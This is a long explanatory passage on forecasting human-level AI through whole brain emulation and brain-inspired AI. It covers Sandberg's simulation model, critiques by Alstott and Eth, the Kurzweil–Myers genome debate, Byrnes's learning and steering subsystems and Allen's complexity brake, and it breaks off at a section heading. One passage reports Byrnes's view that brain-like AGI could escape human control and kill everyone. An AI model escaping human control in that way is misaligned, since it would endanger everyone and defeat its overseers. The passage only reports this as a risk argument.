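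Here is one run with invented numbers. The level is 5, so the emulation needs 10^22 FLOPS. The budget is $10 million, so each dollar must buy 10^15 FLOPS, which the computing curve reaches in 2058. Research begins in 2026. Scanning takes 14 years and is ready in 2040, while neuroscience takes 25 and is ready in 2051. Emulation arrives in 2058 because hardware is ready last.

If only the budget changes, the hardware might be ready in 2053 with $100 million, and emulation would arrive then. With $1 billion, the hardware might be ready in 2048, but emulation would not arrive until the neuroscience was ready in 2051. If the curve had levelled off before a dollar could buy enough processing, emulation would never have arrived in that run.

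### The results of 100,000 runs

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives a 50% probability of emulation by 2064, but it omits the condition that the hardware becomes good enough and wrongly attributes the estimate to the 2008 roadmap. In 20% of Sandberg's runs, the hardware never became good enough. If those runs count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% sometime between 2064 and 2080.

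The 40% is conditional on emulation being possible, which every run assumes. Sandberg left out the chance that it is impossible, which he thought nobody could estimate. He also warned against treating the 20% failure rate as a serious estimate, since it reflects only his guesses about computing.

For someone who accepts all this, the model implies a probability of at least about 40% for human-level AI by 2064, because a human emulation would be sufficient for it.

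Hardware arrived last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg called these shares highly dependent on the model. Runs tended to finish earlier when scanning or neuroscience came last than when hardware did, partly because he had assumed that research would begin within 30 years but had made no such assumption about computing.

Which prerequisite arrives last also affects how many emulations people could run at first. If hardware comes last, a million dollars buys at most one emulation at normal speed, by definition. If neuroscience comes last, computers will have kept getting cheaper, and the same money might buy hundreds. In the most extreme runs it bought billions or more, though Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take those.

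### Changing the computing data

Sandberg's main results use computing data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Earlier versions of his paper used a 2001 dataset from the economist William Nordhaus, and he reports those results in an appendix. In another appendix, he replaces the S-shaped curve with an exponential one, which never levels off.

| Computing assumption | Median year | Middle half of successful runs | Runs that never get the hardware | Most often last |
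|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware (56%) |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None in principle | Hardware |

With the Nordhaus data, only 49% of runs ever achieve emulation. The median date among these is 2059, five years earlier, and 10% finish before 2040. Counting the failures, the chance of emulation by 2059 is only about 25%. The median is probably earlier because computing levels off sooner, so runs that need a lot of processing fail and the easier ones that remain finish early. Hardware is also a less common bottleneck among the successful runs, with 32% held up by it.

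The exponential curve has the opposite effect, making the median 51 years later. It removes the ceiling on computing, so the hardware always arrives eventually, but a single exponential follows the long-run trend and misses the faster growth that Sandberg saw in the data after 2000. He considered fitting separate exponentials to different periods but pointed out that a modeller could then get almost any growth rate by choosing where the last period begins.

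Sandberg wrote that the alternative data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". That holds for the conclusion that the probability of emulation could rise from negligible to substantial within a few decades, but not for the date, because the choice of curve moves the median from the middle of this century to the next century.

The historical data barely constrain a curve that runs to 2100. In the main version of the model, the 90% range for computing power in that year spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of the range, a dollar buys about 3 × 10^52 instructions per second. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer storing each bit in a single atom could perform up to 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. A dollar would therefore have to buy about three trillion kilograms of such computers.

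The amount of processing required may also be wrong. Sandberg found that emulation was unlikely to be feasible if it needed more than 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he described as roughly the proteome level. The 2008 table puts that level at 10^26 FLOPS, or about 10^20 MIPS if an instruction counts as one operation. He doesn't explain this ten-million-fold difference. It may be only a slip in the text, but if the program contains the same mistake, its hardware dates are too late.

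Other omissions would make the dates too early. The model has no budget for scanning. It calculates how much electricity an emulation would use but ignores the cost, even though in some runs the emulation needs more electricity than the world generated in 2010. It also leaves out memory, because Sandberg expected enough memory to be available many years before enough processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between processors are now the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

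### The guess about neuroscience

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how long researchers will need to learn how to turn a scan into a working emulation, and better data on computing would not fix it. Sandberg called this "the hardest part to estimate". Progress depends on funding, luck, skill, and whether researchers' methods happen to suit the way the brain works.

For scanning, Sandberg could look at other projects that had scaled up a measuring technique. But scan interpretation is open-ended, and nobody knows which past projects it resembles. It might be like sequencing the genome, where researchers knew what to do and had to do a lot of it, or like a problem that stays unsolved for a century. Researchers will find out which by working on it, and he expected the answer to come "too late to be useful" for forecasting.

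Sandberg dealt with this by choosing a wide distribution. A standard deviation of 30 years expresses a lot of doubt, but the figure is itself a guess. The 100,000 runs only calculate what it implies when combined with his other guesses, so they don't make it more accurate. He described the model as largely a combination of his own prior guesses and advised readers to take its predictions "with a great deal of salt". He still thought it useful, because anyone can change one guess and see how the predictions change.

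Sandberg noted that faster progress in computing would make the forecast depend more on this guess. If hardware, the better-understood prerequisite, is ready early, the date of emulation depends on scanning and neuroscience, including the prerequisite that nobody knows how to estimate. He suggested breaking scan interpretation into smaller problems, some of which might be easier to forecast.

### Prerequisites that the forecasts leave out

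Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that most forecasts of emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it requires. The rest may include the bottleneck. The 2008 roadmap, for example, lists twenty capabilities, from preserving the tissue to simulating the body's surroundings, but forecasts dates for only two, storage and processing power. Sandberg's model covers more of the work but reduces it to three dates.

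Squeezing several technologies into one item can make a forecast too optimistic. Suppose three technologies each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2060, and that progress in each is independent of the others. The chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A forecaster who treats them as one item with a 50% chance would give an estimate four times too high. The real overestimate would be smaller, since technologies that share funding and researchers tend to advance together.

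Alstott also argued that forecasters can identify bottlenecks even when their forecasts are noisy. Suppose, in another invented example, that the best guesses for two technologies are 2040 and 2070, each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 years. These figures are too uncertain to give a reliable date for emulation, but the second technology would arrive last about 98% of the time. Research funders could use that result, because money spent on the first technology would almost never bring emulation forward. If the guesses were 2040 and 2045, the second would arrive last only about 64% of the time, and the forecast would be much less useful for choosing what to fund.

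This is compatible with the roadmap's claim that work can proceed on every technology at once, but a slow technology can still delay the others. Sandberg and Bostrom add that slow progress in one area can reduce the demand for results from other areas, and with it their funding, or turn researchers towards work that doesn't lead to emulation. For instance, someone who builds a machine for scanning whole brains will struggle to pay for it if nobody can interpret the scans.

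*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) examined whether emulation was plausible by 2063. Its requirements match the roadmap's, except that it counts simulating a body and surroundings separately. Its two largest uncertainties were whether anyone would develop tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. The probes are a likely bottleneck, while the culture matters more for how people would use the technology than for when it arrives.

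Eth and colleagues drew four scenarios from these uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which people achieve emulation and use it for moderately cooperative ends. This gives only limited support for a date, because the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability well below 50%. The year 2063 is very close to Sandberg's median, but the agreement means little because Eth and colleagues chose the 50-year horizon rather than calculating it.

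In his 2017 paper, Eth argued that emulation was unlikely without the probes. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed building models from scans of dead tissue and laboratory experiments on neurons, then using the models to plan further experiments until the models were accurate enough. Eth doubted that this would supply the necessary detail. Researchers can record a single neuron closely with a fine electrode, but they can't use one to follow many kinds of chemical across a large circuit. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a living brain. And neurons influence one another in ways other than spikes and synapses, such as through local electric fields and drifting chemicals. Most of these influences had surprised neuroscientists when they were discovered, and Eth expected more surprises.

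These are good reasons to want recordings from living brains, but they don't show that the recordings must come from nanoscale probes or cover every part of the brain. If neurons of the same type follow the same rules, researchers might learn the rules from small samples and apply them to the rest of the scan. Eth called the probes the only foreseeable technology that could collect the necessary data, but that claim depends on how well people can predict new technology.

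If Eth is right, though, Sandberg's formula needs another term. The model counts the time neuroscience needs from the start of serious research, whereas Eth thinks part of the work must wait for probes that nobody has built. If the probes arrived in 2060 and neuroscientists then took 15 years to learn what they needed from them, emulation could not arrive before 2075, even if research had begun in 2014 and the computers had been ready for decades. The roadmap, by contrast, had found few clear cases in which one technology must wait for another.

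More recent estimates are vaguer about the date. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay based on the research for the 2025 report, Schons thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades. He regards getting the data to set each neuron's parameters as a bigger problem than computing speed, which puts the main difficulty in the part of Sandberg's model that is hardest to estimate. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts, is more pessimistic, describing emulation as unlikely in the near term and possibly never achievable. It says that emulation, if it does come, will probably arrive in the distant future, after human-level AI, or both.

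## Learning the brain's methods instead of copying it

Many of the hardest items on the emulation list come from having to reproduce a brain's details. Advocates of reverse-engineering hope to leave most of those details out. Brains exist, they argue, so a lump of matter running on about 20 watts can be intelligent. People also learn to program computers and build rockets, which none of their distant ancestors did, so these skills can't have evolved one by one. In the advocates' view, a more general ability to learn must have evolved instead, and the rules behind it may be far simpler than the tissue that carries them out. Anyone who found those rules could write them into ordinary software and let the software learn the rest.

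### Kurzweil's forecast and the genome

In an interview quoted by Econlib (2005), Kurzweil predicted that a full understanding of the brain's methods would "expand the toolkit of techniques" for building AI. He expected that the resulting machines would match people at things like pattern recognition and could also share knowledge at electronic speed, which people can't do.

Kurzweil returned to the subject in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Ganapati covered his talk for the magazine Wired in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. Kurzweil told her the aim was "to understand the principle of operation of the brain" and not necessarily to build a grand simulation. He pointed out that work on how people hear and speak had already helped engineers develop artificial hearing and speech recognition.

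To show that the brain's design is manageable, he estimated how much information the genome can hold:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits.
2. At 8 bits to the byte, that is 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounded up to 800 million.
3. Removing repetition and compressing the rest leaves about 50 million bytes.
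4. About half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
5. That is equivalent to about a million lines of code, at 25 bytes a line.

Ganapati reported that Terry Sejnowski, who heads a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

The third and fourth steps are the weakest, because Ganapati's report doesn't explain how the sixteenfold compression was derived or why half the genome is attributed to the brain. But the argument can hold without them. Even if nothing compresses and the whole genome concerns the brain, 800 million bytes is only 32 million lines of code, far fewer than the trillions that the people Kurzweil was answering thought a comparable system would need.

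By the same numbers, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Ganapati put the number of synapses in the human cortex at 220 trillion. Recording one byte per synapse would take 275,000 times as much space as the uncompressed genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing and adjusting synapses, and the particular pattern of synapses in an adult brain must come from those rules, chance and experience. Kurzweil accepted this, and said that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until somebody trained it.

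### Myers's objection

The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked the forecast in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He called its premise, that the genome contains the brain's design, "utterly false". In his view, the genome is data and the program is the organism's development. Genes supply molecular tools and conditions for using them. A brain forms as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating all those interactions.

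One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. By Myers's reckoning, Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But RHEB helps to control how cells multiply, and it does so by interacting with other proteins in a complicated pathway. Biologists worked this out by experiment and couldn't have read it off the sequence. (The 12 bytes are a little unfair to Kurzweil. His compression is an average over a genome full of repetition, and nobody would expect a single gene to shrink that much.)

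Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and had used the genome's size only to set an upper limit on how complicated the brain's design could be. Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that this doesn't work either, because the interactions that follow from the initial information keep adding more. He compared it to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that all the operating systems and games that run on it must be simple.

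Information theory supports part of what each man said. The length of a description has a limit of this form:

shortest program for a brain ≤ *G* + *C* + *E*

*G* is the information in the genome. *C* is everything else a computer would need in order to read the genome as a cell does, including the laws of chemistry and the state of a fertilised egg. *E* is information from outside, such as experience. Interactions that only follow rules can't add much to this total, however intricate the result looks, so Myers's seed is less of a problem than he thought. Information from outside can add a great deal. The processor is an example, because programmers wrote the games. A child's brain also gets most of its contents from outside, but it learns them, and a machine with the same learning rules could learn them too, without anybody reverse-engineering the learned contents.

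Myers's point about development is a stronger objection to *C*. A short program that reads the genome as a cell does would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing body, and no computer could run it. For comparison, the 2008 roadmap estimated that modelling an adult brain molecule by molecule would take 10^43 FLOPS. Kurzweil's million lines would have to be ordinary code that reaches the same result without simulating the chemistry. Nobody has shown that such code would be as short as the genome. It might be shorter, since much of the genome's information about the brain probably concerns building cells and keeping them alive.

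Kurzweil also argued that the brain is built from repeated modules, with about ten billion copies of one small module in the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, and about a billion copies of a more complicated one in the cortex. Myers agreed that the cortex has similar elements throughout but said that each neuron is also "as unique as a snowflake", and that a brain of identical neurons wouldn't work. If he is right, copying one module a billion times and switching on the result wouldn't produce a working brain. His objection is weaker if the modules start out alike and become different as they learn.

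The argument supports only a limit on how much design a newborn brain can contain. That limit doesn't indicate how long people will take to find the design. A compressed file looks like noise, and people could spend a very long time deciphering a few million lines of unknown code in an unknown language.

### The missing baseline

Kurzweil based his date on a different argument, that technology for studying the brain improves exponentially. Ganapati's headline gave the date as 2020, but *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), a MetaFilter discussion, quoted the headline with 2030. Kurzweil said he had meant that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. Myers said the difference didn't matter, because Kurzweil had no way to measure how much people already knew, how much they needed to know or how quickly they were learning it.

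If people understand a fraction *f* of what they need, and their understanding doubles every *d* years, they will finish after *d* × log₂(1/*f*) years. If it doubles every two years, they need about 20 years starting from a thousandth and about 40 starting from a millionth. If it doubles every four years, they need twice as long. The forecast therefore depends on both numbers, but Kurzweil gave neither, and it's hard to say what the unit of understanding would be.

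The total may also grow as people learn more. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) argued that neuroscientists keep finding further levels of complexity the deeper they look. On prediction, it took a position between the two men. It broadly accepted Kurzweil's picture of technological progress but doubted that anyone could apply it to a single technology, where obstacles and breakthroughs are impossible to predict. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later developed a similar objection.

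Nobody has reverse-engineered the brain, so the prediction for 2020 failed, but the one for 2030 is still open. Myers also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get a complete description of what the protein does. He was right, partly on the grounds that predicting how a protein folds was an essential first step and still unsolved. In late 2020 the AI company DeepMind largely solved that problem for single proteins.

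### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed a much more detailed version of the argument. He agrees that the genome limits the complexity of the brain's design, but he thinks people's ability to learn rocket engineering is a better reason to expect a simple design. An algorithm that can learn a subject so unlike anything in human evolution can't depend on many special assumptions about that subject. It probably depends on very general ones, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things.

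Byrnes calls the machine he has in mind brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). He thinks it could escape human control and kill everyone, and he wishes researchers would stop working out the brain's learning algorithms until they know how to make such a machine safe.

*Two subsystems*, part of a series of posts that Byrnes last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions that don't. A region learns from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning during the animal's life.

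| | Learning part | Steering part |
|---|---|---|
| Main regions | Cortex, striatum, hippocampus, cerebellum | Hypothalamus, brainstem |
| Share of brain volume | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| At birth | Produces nothing useful | Already works |
| Job | Builds a model of the world and learns skills | Runs inborn reactions and sends rewards to the learning part |
| What an AI developer needs from it | The learning algorithm, its settings and how its components connect | The few drives that make general intelligence possible |

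The learning part learns from scratch in the sense that it starts without content. It still has an inborn structure and inborn rules, just as an artificial neural network has a design before anyone trains it. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run similar algorithms and still learn very different things, because the squirrel's steering part rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status.

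The steering part also acts on its own when learning would be too slow. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have used the visual cortex for this. The cortex learns its own categories, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent birds.

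He cites several kinds of evidence. The cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although different areas handle vision, language, movement and planning. A single learning algorithm given different inputs would explain that. Research also suggests that the brainstem controls most of what newborns do, and that the cortex takes over gradually. Finally, clusters of tiny neurons called granule cells seem to mix their incoming signals at random. If they do, later cells must learn what the mixed signals mean before they can use them.

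None of this is settled, and Byrnes says that few neuroscientists ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. One commenter objected that neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything. Byrnes asked whether this still held without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that cross the retina before an animal can see. The commenter replied that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex. That fits Byrnes's view, because the cortex could be learning from signals the body generates. It also fits the commenter's view that evolution gives the cortex a head start and that setting up a brain and training it overlap. If much of that head start is necessary, researchers will have more to reverse-engineer than Byrnes expects.

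The general picture has support from outside AI safety. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis". The article's author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain.

Others had earlier looked to neuroscience for a shortcut to AI. The engineer and neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the whole cortex runs one common algorithm, and his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* again separates an old brain from a new one. In a 2017 article in *Neuron*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and three colleagues argued that studying brains would be vital to building intelligent machines. In second-hand accounts, participants in an online discussion recalled his co-founder Shane Legg saying that reverse-engineering looked easier than expected, because groups of neurons seemed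 to run algorithms that AI researchers would recognise. One participant complained that Legg hadn't answered his objections about why it would happen so soon.

### What a developer could leave out

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering part by whether intelligence needs them. He guesses that the essentials include curiosity, perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language, and some signals that help organise the learning part. A machine that knows nothing has no reason to explore unless it is curious, but if curiosity were its only drive, it might study the shapes of clouds forever.

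Byrnes thinks developers could leave out most other human drives, including hunger, disgust and the social instincts. His evidence is that people's social instincts vary enormously. Some sociopaths understand the world well and carry out elaborate plans, and he says anyone would call a machine with their abilities AGI. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't need typical social instincts, but weaker evidence that it needs none, because, as he admits, even sociopaths seem more interested in manipulating people than toys.

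Developers could also leave out much of the brain's machinery. Byrnes gives the example of a circuit of 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity round and round. An emulation would model every neuron and connection, but a developer who understood the circuit could replace it with one line of code, *y* = sin(*ωt* + *φ*). Developers also wouldn't need to know which muscles contract when a person vomits, although the brain contains that information.

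Byrnes therefore claims that the principles of human intelligence may be far easier to understand than the complete nervous system of a microscopic worm. He wants to explain only a particular set of human abilities, such as learning language and writing programs, whereas a complete account of the worm would have to cover every behaviour that helps it survive and reproduce, including tiny effects that matter once in a dozen generations. A molecule that slightly changes how the worm twitches might be a useful signal or a waste product, and researchers may never find out which.

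In a post announcing the end of the first version of his series, Byrnes compares understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI to knowing how to train a convolutional network, a kind of neural network often used on images. Engineers routinely train such networks without being able to explain what each connection ends up doing.

This approach depends on the brain's important principles being separable from its other details, which researchers can't confirm until they have found those principles. Researchers who leave a detail out of an emulation can at least compare the model with a real brain, but those who leave out nearly everything can only build the machine and see whether it learns.

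### From the algorithm to a trained machine

Finding the algorithm wouldn't immediately produce human-level AI. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes estimated what would remain to be done. He assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that people can understand, that it differs fundamentally from today's neural networks, and that somebody finds it before anyone builds human-level AI another way. He said he didn't quite believe these assumptions and was adopting them for the sake of argument.

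The anchor in the title comes from a draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It estimates how much computing a brain does between birth and adulthood:

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^24 operations

Cotra estimated that this would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She gave the method only 5% of the weight in her forecast, reasoning that if so little computing were enough, some rich company would probably have built such an AI already. She also thought AI would need about a thousand times as much computing as a brain to learn the same things.

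Byrnes answered that no company could have used an algorithm that nobody had discovered. He also thought the thousandfold penalty adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction. The figure of 10^15 already describes what a computer needs to do the brain's work, and a programmer who understood the algorithm could lower it with shortcuts like the sine wave. On his assumptions, training could plausibly cost less than $10 million.

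In the 2008 roadmap, emulating a brain at the level of electrophysiology takes 10^22 operations per second, ten million times the 10^15 Byrnes starts from. If he is right, hardware is hardly an obstacle to human-level AI.

He then estimated the time needed to turn a discovery into a product:

- **Tools.** Seven years separated AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular in 2012, from the large language model GPT-2 in 2019. Engineers could reuse much of the equipment and expertise built up since, so Byrnes guessed that a new kind of algorithm would take 3 to 6 years.
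- **Training.** DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with 10^23 operations in 14 days. Ten times as many would take 140 days at the same speed, so the machine would live through about 80 seconds of experience every second. Byrnes allowed for one or two full runs and many smaller ones, and thought that training might add less than 5 years.

Together these gave less than ten years from understanding the algorithm to widely used, industrial-scale systems. By "plausible", Byrnes meant a probability of more than about 25%, so the ten-year figure isn't a median. The training time also depends on splitting the work among many chips. If the machine could learn only by handling real objects and talking to people, faster chips wouldn't help much, though he expected videos, books and virtual environments to provide most of what it needed.

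### How Byrnes gets a date

The series adds estimates for the discoveries. Byrnes thinks researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer the learning part within the next decade or two, though it might take longer. The essentials of the steering part might take a competent researcher a couple of tries, or they might be extremely hard. He now expects scaling up, debugging and training to add only a couple of years. In the notation used earlier, with *L* and *S* for the years in which researchers understand the learning and steering parts, and *D* for the time from discovery to a trained machine:

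*R* = max(*L*, *S*) + *D*

If the learning part took 15 years, the steering part 5 and development 2, brain-like AGI would arrive in 17 years.

In 2025 Byrnes said that brain-like AGI would probably arrive within 25 years, though he wasn't overwhelmingly confident. The January 2026 revision gives a range of 5 to 25 years for a superintelligent version, a higher standard than human-level AI. He adds that it might take longer or shorter than that, "who knows".

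The range is a judgement, and the formula only shows how its parts fit together. Emulation forecasts can use price trends to estimate when the hardware will be available. In Byrnes's forecast, hardware is so cheap that the date depends almost entirely on when somebody makes a discovery, and there is no trend for predicting that. He points out that ideas can spread quickly once they work. Neural networks were a niche approach until 2012 and dominated AI a few years later. That is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but many other niche approaches have never caught on.

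Progress in brain-inspired AI also determines when human-level AI arrives only if no other approach produces it first. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that today's language models are not AGI, which is one reason he still thinks the brain-inspired approach matters.

### Koene and Byrnes on what comes first

The original promise of emulation was that people could copy a brain without understanding it. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who founded Carboncopies, has become less sure of that. Byrnes credits him with coining the term "whole brain emulation", and he has concentrated on feasible technology and long-range roadmaps for the field, according to MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014).

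Around 2021, on the podcast *Brain Inspired*, Koene said that he might once have emphasised how little researchers needed to know to emulate a brain. He now called that view "a bit naïve". It assumes that researchers have collected the right data, converted them correctly into the model's settings and chosen the right model. Researchers have to test each of those assumptions. To test a model of the human hippocampus, which is important for memory, they need to know quite a lot about how the hippocampus works.

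Koene kept part of the original idea, that researchers could emulate a man called Steve without understanding everything about him. They would need to understand human brains in general well enough to build a testable model, and would then fit it to Steve using data from his brain.

Byrnes quoted the interview in a post and agreed with its conclusion, but for a different reason. Koene's reason was about validation, while Byrnes thinks that emulating a brain is far harder than finding its learning algorithm. In the comments, Byrnes guessed that emulation was about 100 years away, but he wouldn't rule out brain-inspired AI in 20 or 30 years.

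Byrnes also gave the best reply to his own view, which is that people can run a program that factorises large numbers without knowing how it works, so an emulator might likewise copy the brain's low-level workings without learning its algorithms. He answered that this works for software because engineers know exactly how a processor carries out instructions, but nobody understands neurons that well. Neurons may have subtle properties that researchers won't think to measure until they understand what the circuit is for.

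In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes associated the opposite view with Robin Hanson and the researcher known as Davidad, but warned that he might have misunderstood them.

Koene's argument only partly supports Byrnes's case for brain-inspired AI. To check a model of the hippocampus, researchers need to know which signals a real one produces, what damage to it causes, and how quickly it stores a memory. They could know all this without being able to design a system that does the same job. So validation requires some understanding, but perhaps not enough to build an AI. Byrnes's point about hidden properties of neurons supports his case better, because there the people building the emulation need to know how the circuit works.

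### What an unfinished emulation might provide

If emulating a brain requires understanding its learning algorithms, then the prerequisites for emulation include all the prerequisites for brain-inspired AI. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes concludes that people trying to emulate a brain would learn enough along the way to build brain-like AGI, and that somebody would presumably build it before the emulation was ready.

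Turning the brain's algorithm into a trained machine takes *D* years, and people working on emulation can continue during that time. If *D* is five, emulation can come first only if they finish the scanning, the translation and everything else within five years of the algorithm being understood. Anyone who expects the scans to take decades longer than that should expect brain-inspired AI to come first.

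*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the argument using the idea of a partial brain emulation, which is anything that reproduces some of what makes brains powerful, even if it can't speak or think. An accurate long-term model of one neuron might count. Some features of the brain are much easier to record, understand or compute than others, so researchers will probably get them one at a time over many years. AI companies could use each piece as it appeared, without waiting for a complete human brain emulation.

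Shortcuts could make this more likely. If researchers can't measure how some part of the brain works, they may train a neural network to fill the gap. The result could behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually stop doing so, because its way of learning came from the network and not from a human. It would be a poor emulation but might be a capable AI, and it would show other developers how to combine emulated parts of the brain with ordinary machine learning.

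A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested getting round the problem by recording a person's brain activity and behaviour and training a network to predict both, which wouldn't require anyone to understand the brain. Byrnes replied that the network couldn't contain a memory that the person never recalled during recording, so it wouldn't be an emulation of that person. He thought that, as a way to build AI, this method would probably do worse than training on video, which is far cheaper and more plentiful than brain recordings.

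Some supporters of emulation want its results to spread this way. Schons describes brain emulations as scientific tools for finding nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere. If AI developers learned what they needed this way, human-level AI wouldn't depend on a finished emulation.

The order could change if emulation researchers made progress mainly on prerequisites that reveal little about learning. Wiring maps may be one of these, because a finished map might leave the learning algorithm undiscovered. It would then bring emulation closer without doing the same for brain-inspired AI. A reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly accepts its argument but makes an exception for mapping the connections of whole brains, and even the essay's author has a little sympathy for that exception.

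## The view that the brain is too complex to put on a schedule

Emulating the brain and reverse-engineering it both require neuroscience that nobody has done yet, and forecasters have mostly guessed how long that will take. Some sceptics doubt that anyone can do better, because researchers keep finding more about the brain to explain.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made this case in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 essay for MIT Technology Review. Kurzweil expected the singularity, the point at which machines surpass all human abilities, around 2045. Allen and Greaves accepted that it might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a set of reading notes).

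### The complexity brake

*Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, an outline by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, begins the argument with the point that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. These routes correspond closely to brain-inspired AI, emulation and engineered AI. Human-level AI would arrive when the first of them succeeds, so Allen and Greaves have to show that all three will take until after 2045.

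In their best-known argument, Allen and Greaves wrote that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. According to a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Faster computers don't remove this difficulty, because researchers still have to work out which program to run on them.

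The formula given earlier for Kurzweil's forecast, *d* × log₂(1/*f*), treats the total to be understood as fixed. To add the brake, suppose that understanding doubles every *d* years while the known total doubles every *b* years. The time to finish is then

log₂(1/*f*) ÷ (1/*d* − 1/*b*)

Suppose people understand a thousandth of what they need to know about the brain, and their understanding doubles every two years. They finish in about 20 years if the amount they need to know stays fixed, in about 40 if that amount doubles every four years, and never if it doubles every two.

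Researchers' estimate of how much there is to know about the brain grows, but the brain isn't getting more complicated, so the brake can't operate forever. Its main effect on a forecast is to make *f* look bigger than it is. Someone who believes that 1% of the work is done may later find that the true figure was 0.1%, which adds six or seven years to the forecast if understanding doubles every two years.

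Sciences sometimes become simpler, too. The periodic table gave chemists a single scheme for dozens of elements they had studied separately. Allen and Greaves could answer that nobody can schedule such a discovery, and they did stress that breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them. But unpredictable breakthroughs might also come early. Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's date, but a weaker reason to be confident that human-level AI will come later.

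The complexity brake also matters less if people can leave most of the brain unexplained. Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's timeline would require much faster progress in understanding "every facet of the human brain". Byrnes wants to understand only the learning algorithm and a few drives. If those are enough, AI developers can ignore most of the complexity that neuroscientists keep discovering.

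### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied the same month in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, even though the title of Allen's essay played on it. Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and hadn't addressed the book's arguments. The complaint may be fair, but it doesn't show that Allen was wrong about the brain.

Kurzweil's genome argument is more useful against one of Allen and Greaves's claims. In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling quotes their claim that evolution has "precisely shaped" every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. This can't be literally true, because the genome is too small to specify every connection separately. But the complexity brake still applies, because the genome's rules may be hard to find.

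Daniel Honan reported for Big Think that Allen told Forbes that engineering a brain was like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine. Kurzweil called such objections "scientist's pessimism". In his view, scientists are so absorbed in the problems of a technology's next generation that they can't take a description of its tenth generation seriously.

Kurzweil's reply might explain why experts are too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that they are. It applies best to equipment such as chips and microscopes, where many small improvements add up and specialists can easily underrate the total. The blacksmith, however, needs ideas about heat and pressure that nobody around him has, and a better hammer won't supply them. The reply therefore defends Kurzweil's forecasts about equipment better than his forecast about understanding the brain.

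### A microchip as a test case

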